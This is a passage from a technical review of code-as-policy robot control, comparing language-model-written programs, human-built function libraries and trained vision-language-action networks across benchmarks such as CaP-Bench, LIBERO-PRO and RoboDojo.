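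The gain in the overall score comes partly from how the benchmark is scored. Consistency with the previous plan makes up one-eighth of the quality score in each of the benchmark's two stages, and the program selects plans using the same kind of measure. An increase of 17.6 percentage points in consistency could account for most or all of the 2.1-point gain. NAVSIM also calculates the car's motion with a tracking controller and a simple vehicle model, much as CodeWAM's program does, so the program's task is easier than it would be with a real car on a wet road. The consistency figures compare pairs of planned motions, not the movements of a car whose situation depends on the plans it has already followed.

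## How much of the success belongs to the functions people built?

If a robot has a function called `stack_objs_in_order`, a language model can make it build a tower of blocks with one line of code that calls the function. But whoever wrote the function had already worked out how to find each block, grasp it and release it without knocking the others over. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this function to illustrate a problem with earlier code-as-policy systems. The systems' success could come from the model's program or from the functions it calls, and the earlier experiments can't separate the two.

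Fu (2026) argues in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, the dissertation that includes this work, that the model in such systems supplies "orchestration", while engineers supply the abstractions that make it manageable. The objection also applies to LaMPilot, whose functions keep the car in its lane and check whether a gap is safe. To test it, Fu and colleagues had the same models attempt the same tasks with different sets of functions, and presented the results at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

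### Seven tasks in eight versions

The experiments run in CaP-Gym, software that connects a Python interpreter to three robot simulators and also works with real robots. In each turn, the model receives information about the scene and writes a program, which CaP-Gym runs to completion. CaP-Gym includes 187 tasks, and the benchmark, CaP-Bench, uses seven of them: lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, restacking cubes, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other.

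Fu and colleagues tested 12 models. Some were commercial, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the others were open models that anyone can download. Each task has eight versions, called tiers, with 100 trials per tier.

| Tier | Functions | Object positions | Usage examples | Feedback after each program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact, from the simulator | No | None |
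| S2 | High-level | Estimated from camera images | No | None |
| S3 | Low-level | Estimated | Yes | None |
| S4 | Low-level | Estimated | No | None |
| M1 | High-level | Estimated | No | Printed output and error messages |
| M2 | High-level | Estimated | No | As M1, plus camera images |
| M3 | High-level | Estimated | No | As M1, plus a written description of the scene |
| M4 | Low-level | Estimated | Yes | As M3 |

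The model writes a single program in the S tiers and can write several in the M tiers. The software never resets the scene between programs, so a cube that falls off the stack stays where it landed.

### One function at two levels

Here is a program that lifts a red cube with the high-level functions, slightly shortened from one that Gemini 3 Pro wrote:

```python
pos, quat = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
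open_gripper()
goto_pose(pos, quat, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
goto_pose(pos + np.array([0, 0, 0.2]), quat)
```

The first line returns a position and orientation for the gripper. With only the low-level functions, Gemini 3 Pro needed more than 20 lines to do the same thing. This is a condensed version:

```python
cam = get_observation()["robot0_robotview"]
rgb = cam["images"]["rgb"]
depth = cam["images"]["depth"]
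masks = segment_sam3_text_prompt(rgb, "red cube")
mask = max(masks, key=lambda m: m["score"])["mask"]
grasps, scores = plan_grasp(depth, cam["intrinsics"],
                            mask.astype(np.int32))
best = cam["pose_mat"] @ grasps[np.argmax(scores)]
pos = best[:3, 3]
quat = R.from_matrix(best[:3, :3]).as_quat()
```

The program gets a colour image and a depth image, then calls SAM 3, a trained network that marks the pixels matching a phrase. Another network proposes grasps and scores them. These grasps are relative to the camera, so the program multiplies the best one by a matrix that converts it to the room's coordinates. The last two lines extract the grasp's position and its orientation, which is a quaternion (four numbers).

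The last line is easy to get wrong. SciPy, the standard scientific library that performs the conversion, puts the number called w last by default, but the function that calculates the arm's joint angles needs it first. If the program doesn't reorder the numbers, Python may report no error and the gripper will turn to the wrong angle. The high-level function handles such details.

Even the low-level functions rely on a lot of human engineering. Besides the two trained networks, `plan_grasp` shifts every proposed grasp by 12 centimetres and has separate settings for the handover task. So S4 measures how well a model can program with ordinary robotics software, which is a much higher-level task than controlling motors.

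### Success with fewer ready-made functions

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4, but only the step from S2 to S3 changes the level of the functions. The step from S1 to S2 replaces exact positions with camera estimates, and the step from S3 to S4 removes the usage examples. The step from S2 to S3 removes the high-level functions but also adds those examples, which helped almost every model. The high-level functions therefore probably contribute more to success than the drop from S2 to S3 suggests.

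More programs also failed to run when they used low-level functions, particularly programs written by open models. Fu and colleagues conclude that this explains only part of the fall in success. The longer programs took more time to write. For stacking cubes, Gemini 3 Pro's average writing time rose from 9.6 seconds in S2 to 23.8 seconds in S3. The rest of the trial shortened from 10.4 to 4.6 seconds, perhaps because more programs stopped early.

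Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience programming robots, wrote programs with the same functions. Their programs succeeded in 88.5% of single-turn trials on average, while the strongest models averaged just over 30% in a single attempt.

However, the people could run their programs, read the errors and revise the code as often as they liked, while the models had to submit their first draft. Lifting and stacking took people a few hours each. Peg insertion and the two-arm handover took two to three weeks per task, partly because the underlying software kept changing. The comparison shows that the functions are good enough for a reliable program to exist, but not whether people write better first drafts than the models.

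The objection would be strongest if any sensible model could succeed with the high-level functions, and that isn't the case. Qwen 2.5 Coder, a small open model, stacked the cubes in only 4% of trials in S2, compared with 73% for the human program. In one of its programs, the arm moved to a point above the green cube and opened its gripper without ever picking up the red one. (Reinforcement learning in the simulator later raised its success to 44%.)

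NVIDIA tested ASPIRE, a coding agent that builds its own skill library, with different models but the same functions. ASPIRE did better with stronger models, so the functions don't contain the whole solution, even when they handle most of the difficult geometry.

### What ready-made functions leave out

High-level functions can also prevent a program from doing something useful. For example, `sample_grasp_pose` has a built-in way of finding an object that the program can't change. With low-level functions, one program for wiping up a brown spill tried several ways to find it. It first used Molmo 2, a network that points to things in images, to find a point on the spill, then used SAM 3 to outline the area around that point. If Molmo 2 found nothing, the program searched for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid".

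Fu and colleagues conclude that high-level functions make success easier but restrict what a program can express. They support this with examples but didn't measure how often working without those functions made a trial succeed that would otherwise have failed. A program can work around some faults in a high-level function. In one restacking trial, `sample_grasp_pose` returned a point close to the robot's base, far from the cube. The model's next program checked for such results and used the cube's position instead.

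Better evidence comes from an older system, Language to Rewards, in which a language model writes a numerical reward and an optimiser searches for motions that score well on it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that Language to Rewards solved 90% of its tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in the style of *Code as Policies* that was limited to primitives.

### Feedback in text and pictures

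Most models did better in M1, where they could read their program's output and error messages and try again. They often added print statements to show the program's estimate of an object's position. Some programs also tested whether the task was complete, for instance by checking that one cube was higher than the other.

Adding raw camera images in M2 made the results worse than in M1. Fu and colleagues suggest that models rarely learn to reason about code and pictures of physical tasks together, but they didn't test this explanation.

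In M3, a separate vision-language model describes the scene before the first program. After each program, it compares the old and new images, describes what changed and judges whether the task is complete. The researchers call this visual differencing. The code-writing model receives the descriptions as text, which worked better than either raw images or printed output alone.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the descriptions for all the coding models, so a weak coding model in M3 gets a stronger model's judgement as well as words instead of pictures. The gain may not come from the change in format. Fu and colleagues chose the strongest model available to write the descriptions and didn't test weaker ones. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the method still depends on how well a vision model can compare two images.

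Feedback makes trials longer. With Gemini 3 Pro, a stacking trial averaged 20.0 seconds in S2, 60.8 seconds in M1 and 113.6 seconds in M3.

M4 combines visual differencing with the low-level functions. Gemini 3 Pro did better in M4 than with high-level functions and a single attempt, and it could match its success in M3. Seeing the result and trying again can therefore make up for much of the help that high-level functions provide, at least with a strong model.

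### Recovering the lost help

CaP-Agent0 builds on M4 by adding a small function library and several candidate programs per turn. Fu and colleagues built the library from the successful programs in S3, pooled across all 12 models and seven tasks. Software extracted the functions the models had defined themselves, and Gemini 3 Pro picked out those that recurred often and weren't specific to one task, leaving nine.

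Eight of them do routine geometry, such as turning a depth image into points in space or placing waypoints 3 centimetres apart along a line. One produces a quaternion with w first, which prevents the ordering mistake described above. The ninth function, `select_top_down_grasp`, contains some strategy. If a is a unit vector in the gripper's direction of approach and z is a unit vector pointing straight up, it keeps a grasp only when

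−a · z > 0.8

This limits the approach to within about 37 degrees of vertical. The function then returns the highest-scoring grasp that remains. Approaching from above is usually safer on a table, but the grasp-scoring network doesn't account for this.

None of the nine functions picks up or stacks anything, unlike the stored programs in *Voyager*, which could complete whole tasks. The models therefore recovered mainly the fiddly calculations inside the high-level functions. The library comes from successful attempts at the seven tasks that the researchers then used to test it. This probably matters little because most of the functions are so general, but each model benefits from what the others worked out.

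In every turn, CaP-Agent0 also generates nine candidate programs, either all from Gemini 3 Pro with different amounts of randomness or three each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model call then combines them into one program. The combined programs tended to include fallbacks from the start, whereas a single model often added one only after a failure, so CaP-Agent0 needed fewer turns than M4. According to *RHO* (2026), each turn takes 11 model calls and a trial can have six turns, for a total of 66 calls.

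These are the results for the version with three models, over 100 trials per task:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Wipe up a spill | 100% |
| Stack cubes | 98% |
| Lift a cube | 97% |
| Restack cubes | 89% |
| Lift an object with two arms | 74% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 20% |
| Insert a peg | 0% |
| Average | 68.3% |

*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists a 45% success rate for GPT-5.2 on the stacking task with one submitted program, so the improvement to 98% is large. Fu and colleagues report that CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks, but its average is still 20 points lower. The human programs ran only once per trial, while CaP-Agent0 could look at the result and write another program. Its wins are therefore stronger evidence that correcting mistakes during a trial helps than that the models write better code.

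When the researchers changed the prompt to demand more careful debugging and checking, the average was 65.4%, a difference small enough to be chance.

CaP-Agent0's failure on peg insertion can't be due to the functions alone, because at least some of the human programs written with the same functions must have inserted the peg. The human programs averaged 88.5% across the seven tasks. If they had all failed at peg insertion, their average could not have exceeded 85.7%, even with perfect scores on the other six.

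Insertion suits this kind of control badly because the robot has to respond continuously to contact. *Contact Harness* (2026) reproduced the system using its public code for real robots and describes each block of code as running open loop, with images compared only afterwards, so the peg may already be jammed by the time the system checks.

### Finding a radio and a soda can

Fu and colleagues also tested CaP-Agent0 on two tasks from BEHAVIOR, a set of simulated household activities. A wheeled humanoid robot had to find and pick up a radio from a table in one task and a soda can from the floor in the other, with 25 trials of each. The robot counted as having reached the object if it got within a metre of it.

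| Program | Reached radio | Picked up radio | Reached can | Picked up can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 88% | 36% | 80% | 72% |
| One program (S3) | 72% | 24% | 52% | 32% |
| CaP-Agent0 | 80% | 56% | 84% | 72% |

The robot often got too close to the radio to see it properly. The human and S3 programs frequently failed at this point, but CaP-Agent0 could move the robot to get a better view. It could also choose a new grasp after knocking the can over.

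CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 32 of 50 trials across both tasks, a clear improvement over the single programs, which succeeded in 14. On the radio task, it beat the human program by only five trials out of 25, which could easily be chance.

These tasks, which Fu and colleagues describe as long-horizon, are shortened versions of the originals. *MobiAgent* (2026), which presents a competing system, points out that the tests include only navigation and grasping. The full activities also include later steps, such as pressing something on the object or putting it somewhere. The results therefore don't show whether CaP-Agent0 could complete a whole household activity.

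### Who supplied the extended actions?

Every tier of CaP-Bench already includes actions that last for many control steps. The low-level function `move_to_joints` runs until the arm has finished moving, and `close_gripper` runs the simulator for 30 steps. In the older theory's terms, each of these calls starts an option whose policy and termination condition an engineer wrote. `goto_pose` is a somewhat longer option, since it can include a safe approach from above. When the researchers remove it, the model has to build the same movement from shorter options.

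No tier of the benchmark makes the model choose a motor command at each control step, so the benchmark doesn't directly test *Voyager*'s claim that programs represent extended actions better. It does show that people supplied the basic extended actions, while the model chose their order, wrote the calculations between them and set the conditions for continuing.

Behaviour over a whole trial also depends partly on the harness, the surrounding software that compares images and calls the model again. CaP-Agent0 can pick up a can it has knocked over because the model received a description of the failure and wrote a new program. Some single programs included their own checks and retries, but CaP-Agent0's advantage over S3 comes largely from not relying on one program.

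Keeping the functions the same and changing only how the model calls them can show what the program itself contributes. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) does roughly this with GPT-6 Astra, which either calls one function at a time or writes Python that can combine the same functions. Writing Python raised the success rate by 14% and cut token use by 65%.

Part of this difference may come from how the model receives images. With separate calls, it receives three camera images after every move, but with code, it receives images only when its program retrieves them. The software also stops a program before its next movement if the task has already succeeded, which prevents the program from undoing a completed task. Still, this is closer to a fair test of programs than a comparison between systems with different functions, and it suggests that programs moderately increase success and reduce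 computation by a larger amount.

Dependence on human-built functions may also be shrinking. The newest model in CaP-Bench dates from December 2025, while *OpenRUA* was published in October 2026. In *OpenRUA*, coding agents receive a few basic tools, documentation for the robot and access to ROS 2, a widely used set of robotics software, but no library of task-specific primitives and no trained robot policy. While working on a task, the agents wrote their own feedback controllers and programs for measuring objects in images and sending motions to the arm.

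Engineers had to write such controllers for LaMPilot, but a model can now supply some of the extended actions. The agents in *OpenRUA* still send their commands through the robot's existing software, including any joint control the manufacturer built in.

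## Do programs do better than networks trained to output motion?

The programs in the previous section used trained networks to find objects and propose grasps, but ordinary software computed the motion. In a VLA, a trained network outputs the motion. It needs no library of control functions, but it has to learn from demonstrations, usually recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

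### How a VLA produces motion

RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, outputs motion as text. At each step, the model gives a few numbers, such as how far the gripper should move along each axis and how much to turn it. The software divides each number's range into 256 bins and assigns a token to each bin. If sideways movements range from −5 to 5 centimetres, each bin is about 0.4 millimetres wide, and a 2-centimetre movement falls in bin 179, counting from zero. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, uses the same method. Both models output one small movement at a time, a few times a second.

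π0, a 2024 model from the company Physical Intelligence, outputs a whole action chunk of continuous values by a method called flow matching. In training, the software takes a chunk A from a demonstration and mixes it with random noise ε of the same size, giving τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ is between 0 and 1. The network receives this mixture with the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To act, it starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps:

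A ← A + 0.1 v(A, τ, images, instruction)

Here v is the network's prediction, and τ rises from 0 to 1 as the noise becomes a chunk. Different noise can lead to different chunks, so if some people reached around an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the network can learn both routes instead of averaging them into a path that hits the obstacle.

A π0 chunk contains 50 commands, which last one second on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. Such a robot normally executes the first half second of a chunk and then gets a new one. π0's successor, π0.5, also produces chunks by flow matching.

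A robot can either pause while the network computes each new chunk or keep moving. If it keeps moving, the new chunk is based on an old image and may take a different route from the current one, which makes the arm jerk. Physical Intelligence's real-time chunking (2025) addresses this by fixing the commands that the robot will execute during the computation. If the robot executes 50 commands a second and the computation takes a tenth of a second, the first five commands of the new chunk must match the old plan, and the network generates the rest to continue smoothly from them.

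### Chunks are extended actions too

In the older theory's terms, a chunk is an option that replays a list of commands and ends when a timer runs out. *Voyager*'s contrast between programs and low-level commands is therefore only a matter of degree for a modern VLA, since each of its choices covers 25 to 50 control steps, compared with 240 for the 12-second overtaking program. Unlike a chunk, a program can also wait for a condition. But it responds only to what its author thought to check, while a VLA that replans twice a second can respond to anything in the new images.

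Chunks also reduce compounding errors, in which a small mistake leads to an unfamiliar view and then to larger mistakes. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* shows that chunks can keep the error from growing exponentially if the machine is stable by itself, meaning that small deviations die out even when the commands don't react to them. An arm with good joint controllers is roughly stable in this sense.

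Suppose the arm's controllers halve any deviation at each step, but the unfamiliar view makes the network add an error of 60% of the deviation. If the network adds this error at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and is 6.7 times as large after 20 steps. If it adds the error only at the start of a ten-step chunk and the other nine commands are correct, the deviation shrinks to about 0.2% of its original size by the end of the chunk. Real networks also make mistakes later in a chunk, so this example is optimistic. Long chunks don't give this protection to a machine that falls over without constant correction.

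### Changed instructions and swapped objects

The LIBERO-PRO benchmark takes simulated tabletop tasks on which VLAs do well and changes one thing about them. One change swaps the positions of objects, such as a frying pan and a moka pot. Another changes the instruction, so that the robot has to put the frying pan instead of the moka pot on the stove. Fu and colleagues tested CaP-Agent0, their code-writing system, on 30 of these tasks and compared it with three VLAs. OpenVLA and π0 scored zero throughout. The table shows the results for π0.5 and for a second version of π0.5 that *Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested on the same three groups of tasks.

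| Change | Task group | CaP-Agent0 | π0.5 | π0.5, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Object | 18% | 1% | 71% |
| New instruction | Goal | 17% | 0% | 45% |
| New instruction | Spatial | 14% | 1% | 42% |
| Swapped positions | Object | 22% | 17% | 78% |
| Swapped positions | Goal | 26% | 38% | 42% |
| Swapped positions | Spatial | 12% | 20% | 59% |

In the original comparison, programs did far better when the instruction changed, but π0.5 did better in two of the three groups when the positions changed. The first result makes sense because it is easy to put a new object name into a program, whereas a VLA may have learned to recognise the scene and ignore the words. Zhang and colleagues saw this even in their better version of π0.5, which sometimes repeated the motion for the original task after the instruction changed.

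But the second version beat CaP-Agent0 in all six rows, so the near-zero scores don't show that trained networks can't follow new instructions. The second version's file name suggests that it was trained on all 130 tasks in the original LIBERO benchmark, which may have made some of the changes less new to it. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how the VLA was trained. CaP-Agent0's scores are also low, though it had no training for these tasks.

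### MAESTRO on a real arm

*MAESTRO* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025; presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2026) made a similar comparison on a real robot arm. In its system, a vision-language model writes programs one step at a time. After each step, the model looks at new images and the program's output, then either continues or rewrites the code. The programs can call tools for measuring depth, proposing grasps from any angle, planning collision-free paths and calculating rotations.

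*MAESTRO* compares its coding agent with π0 and π0.5, both fine-tuned on data from the same type of robot, and with a simpler coding agent. The simpler agent used the same model but had to find objects and choose grasps without specialised tools. Each method had five trials on each of eight tasks, with different objects, positions and instruction wordings. Trials were scored on progress, so a robot that grasps a cabinet's handle without opening the door gets 40 out of 100.

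| Task | π0 | π0.5 | Simpler coding agent | *MAESTRO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a bowl | 74 | 70 | 84 | 98 |
| Fold a towel | 47 | 70 | 29 | 68 |
| Open a cabinet | 5 | 2 | 2 | 68 |
| Turn a cube to show a given face | 23 | 30 | 52 | 88 |
| Cut a banana with a knife | 30 | 14 | 71 | 92 |
| Hang a mug on a holder | 59 | 80 | 46 | 69 |
| Clear a table, largest object first | 18 | 18 | 80 | 93 |
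| Erase a whiteboard, then stack cubes | 12 | 22 | 40 | 63 |
| Average | 33 | 38 | 51 | 80 |

*MAESTRO* scored highest on six tasks. Five trials are too few to tell which system is better when scores are close, as in folding a towel, but the differences on the cabinet and table tasks are large. Clearing the table and following the whiteboard's instructions are closest to the long, multi-stage tasks that *Voyager*'s argument is about, and both coding agents did much better on them than the VLAs. However, these tasks also test memory and the ability to reason about size or read instructions. The VLAs had no explicit memory, so their low scores may have little to do with the form of their output.

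Much of *MAESTRO*'s lead comes from its harness. This software combines error-prone steps into single functions, gives the model instructions for using them, and draws proposed grasps on the camera image so that the model can check them. On three of the tasks, the full system averaged 76.9. With the same tools but no harness, it averaged 33.0, about the same as the simpler agent's 32.3.

### Where trained networks still lead

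*MAESTRO* scored lowest relative to π0.5 on towels and mugs, where the robot has to handle soft material or line up a handle with a hook. Trained networks also did much better on some kinds of tasks in RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated two-armed tasks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (September 2026) had GPT-6 Astra control the grippers directly, giving one target position at a time. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate of 22.5% was higher than that of any trained policy. But DM0.5, the best trained policy at the time, did better on precise tasks (16.8% against 4.0%) and on long ones (19.5% against 8.3%).

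A month later, the same model wrote programs for RoboDojo through PyRUA-Lean, the Python interface in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*. It succeeded in 51.6% of episodes on average, compared with 32.3% for the top entry on the public leaderboard. It also beat the best leaderboard entries at the time on long tasks, by 48.0% to 43.4%, and on precise tasks, by 37.3% to 35.2%.

The averages hide big differences between tasks:

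| RoboDojo task | Programs | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sort nesting dolls by size | 74% | 19% |
| Assemble a stacking toy | 66% | 23% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 8% | 67% |
| Build a tower from blocks and boards | 2% | 83% |
| Play a tile game against an opponent | 0% | 90% |
| Press buttons a given number of times | 0% | 96% |

The right-hand column shows the best score from many policies for each task, so no single network has all these scores. Several of the failures involve contact that the program can't detect, such as whether a button has gone down, or parts that fit too tightly for the precision of its measurements. The trained networks may have learned these movements without explicit measurements. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) found that the model also struggled to coordinate finger contacts when it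 controlled a robotic hand directly.

Some of these gaps depend on the available functions. None of the programs in the table succeeded at swapping blocks, another RoboDojo task. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all five episodes when Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, gave it functions for placing a block on a pad and pressing a button. A coding agent had written these functions beforehand.

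Language models lose less of their performance than trained policies when the scene changes. Ge and colleagues report that when RoboDojo's layouts are randomised, trained policies typically keep 12 to 16% of their original success rate, while GPT-6 Astra with a set of robot tools keeps 87%.

Trained networks have a clearer lead in speed, which these benchmarks barely measure. RoboDojo limits simulated steps but not the model's inference time, and an episode with PyRUA-Lean lasted 12.7 minutes on average. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026), coding agents controlled real arms by writing and running programs during the task. The robot succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task settings, but successful runs took 11 to 51 minutes on average. In one 48.6-minute assembly run, the robot moved for less than a quarter of the time.

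Programs can control some fast movements. In one of Jia and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to throw an object at a target, which requires opening the gripper at the right moment in the swing, and it succeeded in nine of ten trials. But the model can plan a throw like this without time pressure. Writing code for a task in which unexpected events keep happening at that speed would be much harder.

### The same model with different outputs

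All the comparisons with VLAs change the model, its training and the information it receives, as well as the form of the output. CodeAct (2024), the best-known test that keeps the model and the functions fixed, used digital tasks, such as looking up and combining information with software tools. It had 17 language models express their actions as Python, as structured data or as text. Python raised success by up to about 20 percentage points, partly because one piece of code can combine several tools.

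Similar tests now exist for robots. The table gives success rates, and a dash means that nobody tested that form of output.

| Model and tasks | Gripper targets | One function per call | One program in advance | Several programs in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 700 task instances | – | 63.1% | – | 71.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, five RoboDojo tasks | 16% | 52% | 24% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, five RoboDojo tasks | 32% | 60% | 24% | – |
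| GPT-6 Astra, all 42 RoboDojo tasks | 22.5% | – | – | 51.6% |

The first row is the controlled test from *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* mentioned earlier, and it is the strongest evidence for programs. Each form of output had one attempt at each instance. Programs solved 96 instances that separate calls did not, and the reverse was true of 36. But both versions had a limit on calls to the language model, and the version with separate calls reached it in 52 of the 96. Without those cases, the count is a nearly even 44 to 36. Leaving them all out slightly understates the advantage of programs, since some of those attempts would probably have failed even with more calls. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from a program getting more done per call.

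The gain also wasn't larger on longer tasks. For kitchen tasks with one main action, programs raised success from 78.9% to 86.7%. For tasks with several stages, where by *Voyager*'s argument programs should help most, they raised it from 34.4% to 39.4%. This may be because both versions could call a trained policy that performs a whole skill by itself. Without that policy, programs raised success on the multi-stage tasks from 7.5% to 20.0%.

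The second and third rows come from Ge and colleagues. In their tests, a single program written in advance did slightly better than direct control with GPT-6 Astra and slightly worse with Claude Opus 5.5, but with 25 episodes per version, both differences could be due to chance. The model did considerably better when it called the same functions one at a time and saw the result after each. For GPT-6 Astra, the block-swapping task accounts for five of the seven extra successes. These results don't contradict the first row, because there the model could also look at the scene again and write another program.

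The last row has the largest gain, but it is the least controlled comparison because the version that wrote programs also had a tool for locating objects, more time to reason and different instructions.

Direct control is improving quickly too. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine general-purpose models move real arms by giving one gripper target at a time. With at most 40 actions per trial, the best models scored 45 to 48% for progress on six tasks. The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That pace can't last, since a second doubling would take the score past 100%, but an advantage programs have over direct control today may not hold for the next models. Leet and colleagues also cite a study of 12 models by Berman and colleagues, which found direct control less reliable than having the model write code or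 train a policy.

Two other benchmarks could provide more evidence. *CodeActionBench* (2026) lets a model either call tools directly or combine the same tools in Python. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a model either give commands directly or write a program that reads new observations at every control step. It includes driving, walking and flying, but its main experiments did not use programs. The best model solved 16 of 84 tasks, including two of the 11 driving tasks.

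None of these tests compares two versions of the same model trained on the same tasks, one writing programs and the other outputting chunks of motion.

### Training a model to write better programs

Language models that write robot code can also learn from practice. Fu and colleagues' reinforcement learning for Qwen 2.5 Coder, mentioned earlier, is called CaP-RL and takes place in a simulator. The model writes a group of programs for the same task, the simulator runs them, and each gets a reward r. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares each program with its group:

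advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight programs succeed and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The successful programs have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes code like the successful programs more likely.

During training, the functions returned exact object positions. With camera estimates, a correct program might have failed because of a perception error, and the model would have learned to treat that program as wrong. Fu and colleagues then tested the model with camera estimates, in simulation (100 trials per task) and on a real arm (25 trials).

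| Task | Simulation, before | Simulation, after | Real arm, before | Real arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 25% | 80% | 24% | 84% |
| Stack two cubes | 4% | 44% | 12% | 76% |
| Wipe up a spill | 30% | 93% | Not tested | Not tested |

A network trained in simulation to map images to motion often does worse on a real robot because real images look different. In CaP-RL, the model learns which functions to call and in what order, and those functions have the same names and purposes on the simulated and real robots. Separate perception software handles the real images. The model scored higher at stacking on the real arm than in simulation, probably because the real setup was easier. A human-written program also did better there, with 84% compared with 73% in simulation.

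This is good evidence that code carries over well from simulation to reality, but only for two simple tasks that the model had practised. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* tested whether practice also helps on new tasks. It trained a four-billion-parameter model on 45 LIBERO-PRO task instances. On 655 instances of other tasks, some from other benchmarks, the model's success rate rose from 18.8% to 44.1%. The model had apparently learned something general about writing programs for robots, though its programs could still call trained policies for the difficult movements.

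### Programs that call trained policies

*RL-GPT* (Liu, Yuan et al., 2024) combines the two approaches in Minecraft and uses GPT-4 to decide which parts of a task to write as code. One GPT-4 agent splits the task into actions and picks those that seem easy to program, such as crafting a tool at a table. A second agent writes and tests the code. A network learns the remaining actions by reinforcement learning. One of these is finding a tree and walking up to it, which is hard to program because the game's functions don't give the tree's location. The trained network can also call a piece of code as one of its actions.

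*RL-GPT* obtained a diamond in 8% of attempts after three million training steps. Plan4MC, an earlier system that combined a language model with learned skills, obtained none after seven million. VPT, a network trained on human play and then by reinforcement learning, reached 20% but needed 16.8 billion steps.

On robots, the program usually calls the trained policy. *MAESTRO* can call π0.5 for a short task such as picking up an object, but π0.5 doesn't signal when it has finished and keeps moving until something stops it. In the older theory's terms, it is an option without a termination condition. To add one, Shi and colleagues used a second vision-language model that checks the scene about twice a second and stops π0.5 when the task appears complete. On table clearing, the only task they tested it on, this raised progress from 89% to 94% and made the robot 2.3 times as fast.

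*Harness VLA* gives a language model a trained policy as one function among several. The language model chooses the object, moves the arm into position and calls the policy for the moment of contact, trying again if the grasp fails. The model issues one structured command at a time instead of writing a program. On LIBERO-PRO, the second version of π0.5 alone succeeded in 50.0% of trials, compared with 82.4% as part of this system. On the unchanged tasks, where π0.5 alone already succeeded in 95.3% of trials, the system made almost no difference.

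Practice explains part of the gain. The language model could first work on one example of each task and save the steps that succeeded. On the "goal" tasks, the system still followed 79% of changed instructions without these saved steps, compared with 45% for π0.5 alone. But when objects had swapped places, it succeeded in only 31% of trials, compared with 42% for π0.5.

Programs can use trained policies in the same way, and *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* measured how much they contribute by removing them:

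| Tasks | Programs with a trained policy | Programs without one |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 94.0% | 80.5% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, two-armed tasks | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| Kitchen tasks with one main action | 86.7% | 65.6% |
| Kitchen tasks with several stages | 39.4% | 20.0% |

On the two-armed tasks, GPT-6 Astra replaced the trained policy with code that approached the object, closed the gripper and checked the result. In the kitchen, where the robot also has to operate doors and appliances, the trained policy nearly doubled success on the longest tasks.

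## Should the program be fixed before the machine moves, or rewritten as it goes?

In Ge and colleagues' tests on RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra did considerably better when it saw the result of each function call than when it wrote a single program in advance, but that single program was a first draft. A coding agent can also spend hours running and correcting a program before a robot depends on it, and the code can then stay fixed. The fixed program makes no further calls to the coding model and can respond as fast as ordinary software, and people can read all of it before the robot moves. However, it must already contain a suitable response to everything that might happen.

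The alternative is to keep running the model during the task, so that it can write new code when something unexpected happens. This makes every run slower and more expensive. Nobody can inspect the whole program in advance, because most of it hasn't been written yet.

### A program inside the control loop

A walking humanoid robot can't wait for a language model. In *HuGo*, Choi, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write fixed programs for one such robot, the Unitree G1. A trained network moves the joints to follow a command of ten numbers: three for walking and turning, three for the position of each hand, and one for the height of the body. The program reads the positions of the robot and the objects and updates these numbers 50 times a second, or 10 times a second with a different network. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 4.9 seconds for one command in *DrivingBench*, and in that time the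 faster version of *HuGo* updates its command 245 times.

The model receives no library of skills, so it has to work out where the robot should stand and when it should reach. Variables in the program can record the current stage, such as approaching a button, lining up with it or pressing it, so the same observation can lead to different commands at different stages, as in the overtaking program.

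First drafts often fail, so the system refines them in simulation:

1. It runs the program from 100 starting arrangements and picks a failed run.
2. GPT-5.4 writes a short analysis program, which summarises that run in numbers and selects video frames.
3. GPT-5.4 uses these to diagnose the failure and proposes a small change to the code.
4. The system keeps the change only if the success rate rises. It stops after three unsuccessful changes in a row.

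The researchers repeat the whole process ten times per task and keep the best program. This costs about $11 and takes a few hours. The table shows success rates with the faster network. For comparison, Choi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to issue the same ten-number commands.

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Best of ten first drafts | Best of ten after refinement |
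|---|---|---|---|
| Duck under low gates | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Turn sideways through narrow gates | 0% | 67% | 96% |
| Press a button | 7% | 74% | 80% |
| Push a box to a target | 2% | 49% | 89% |
| Lift a box | 0% | 45% | 76% |

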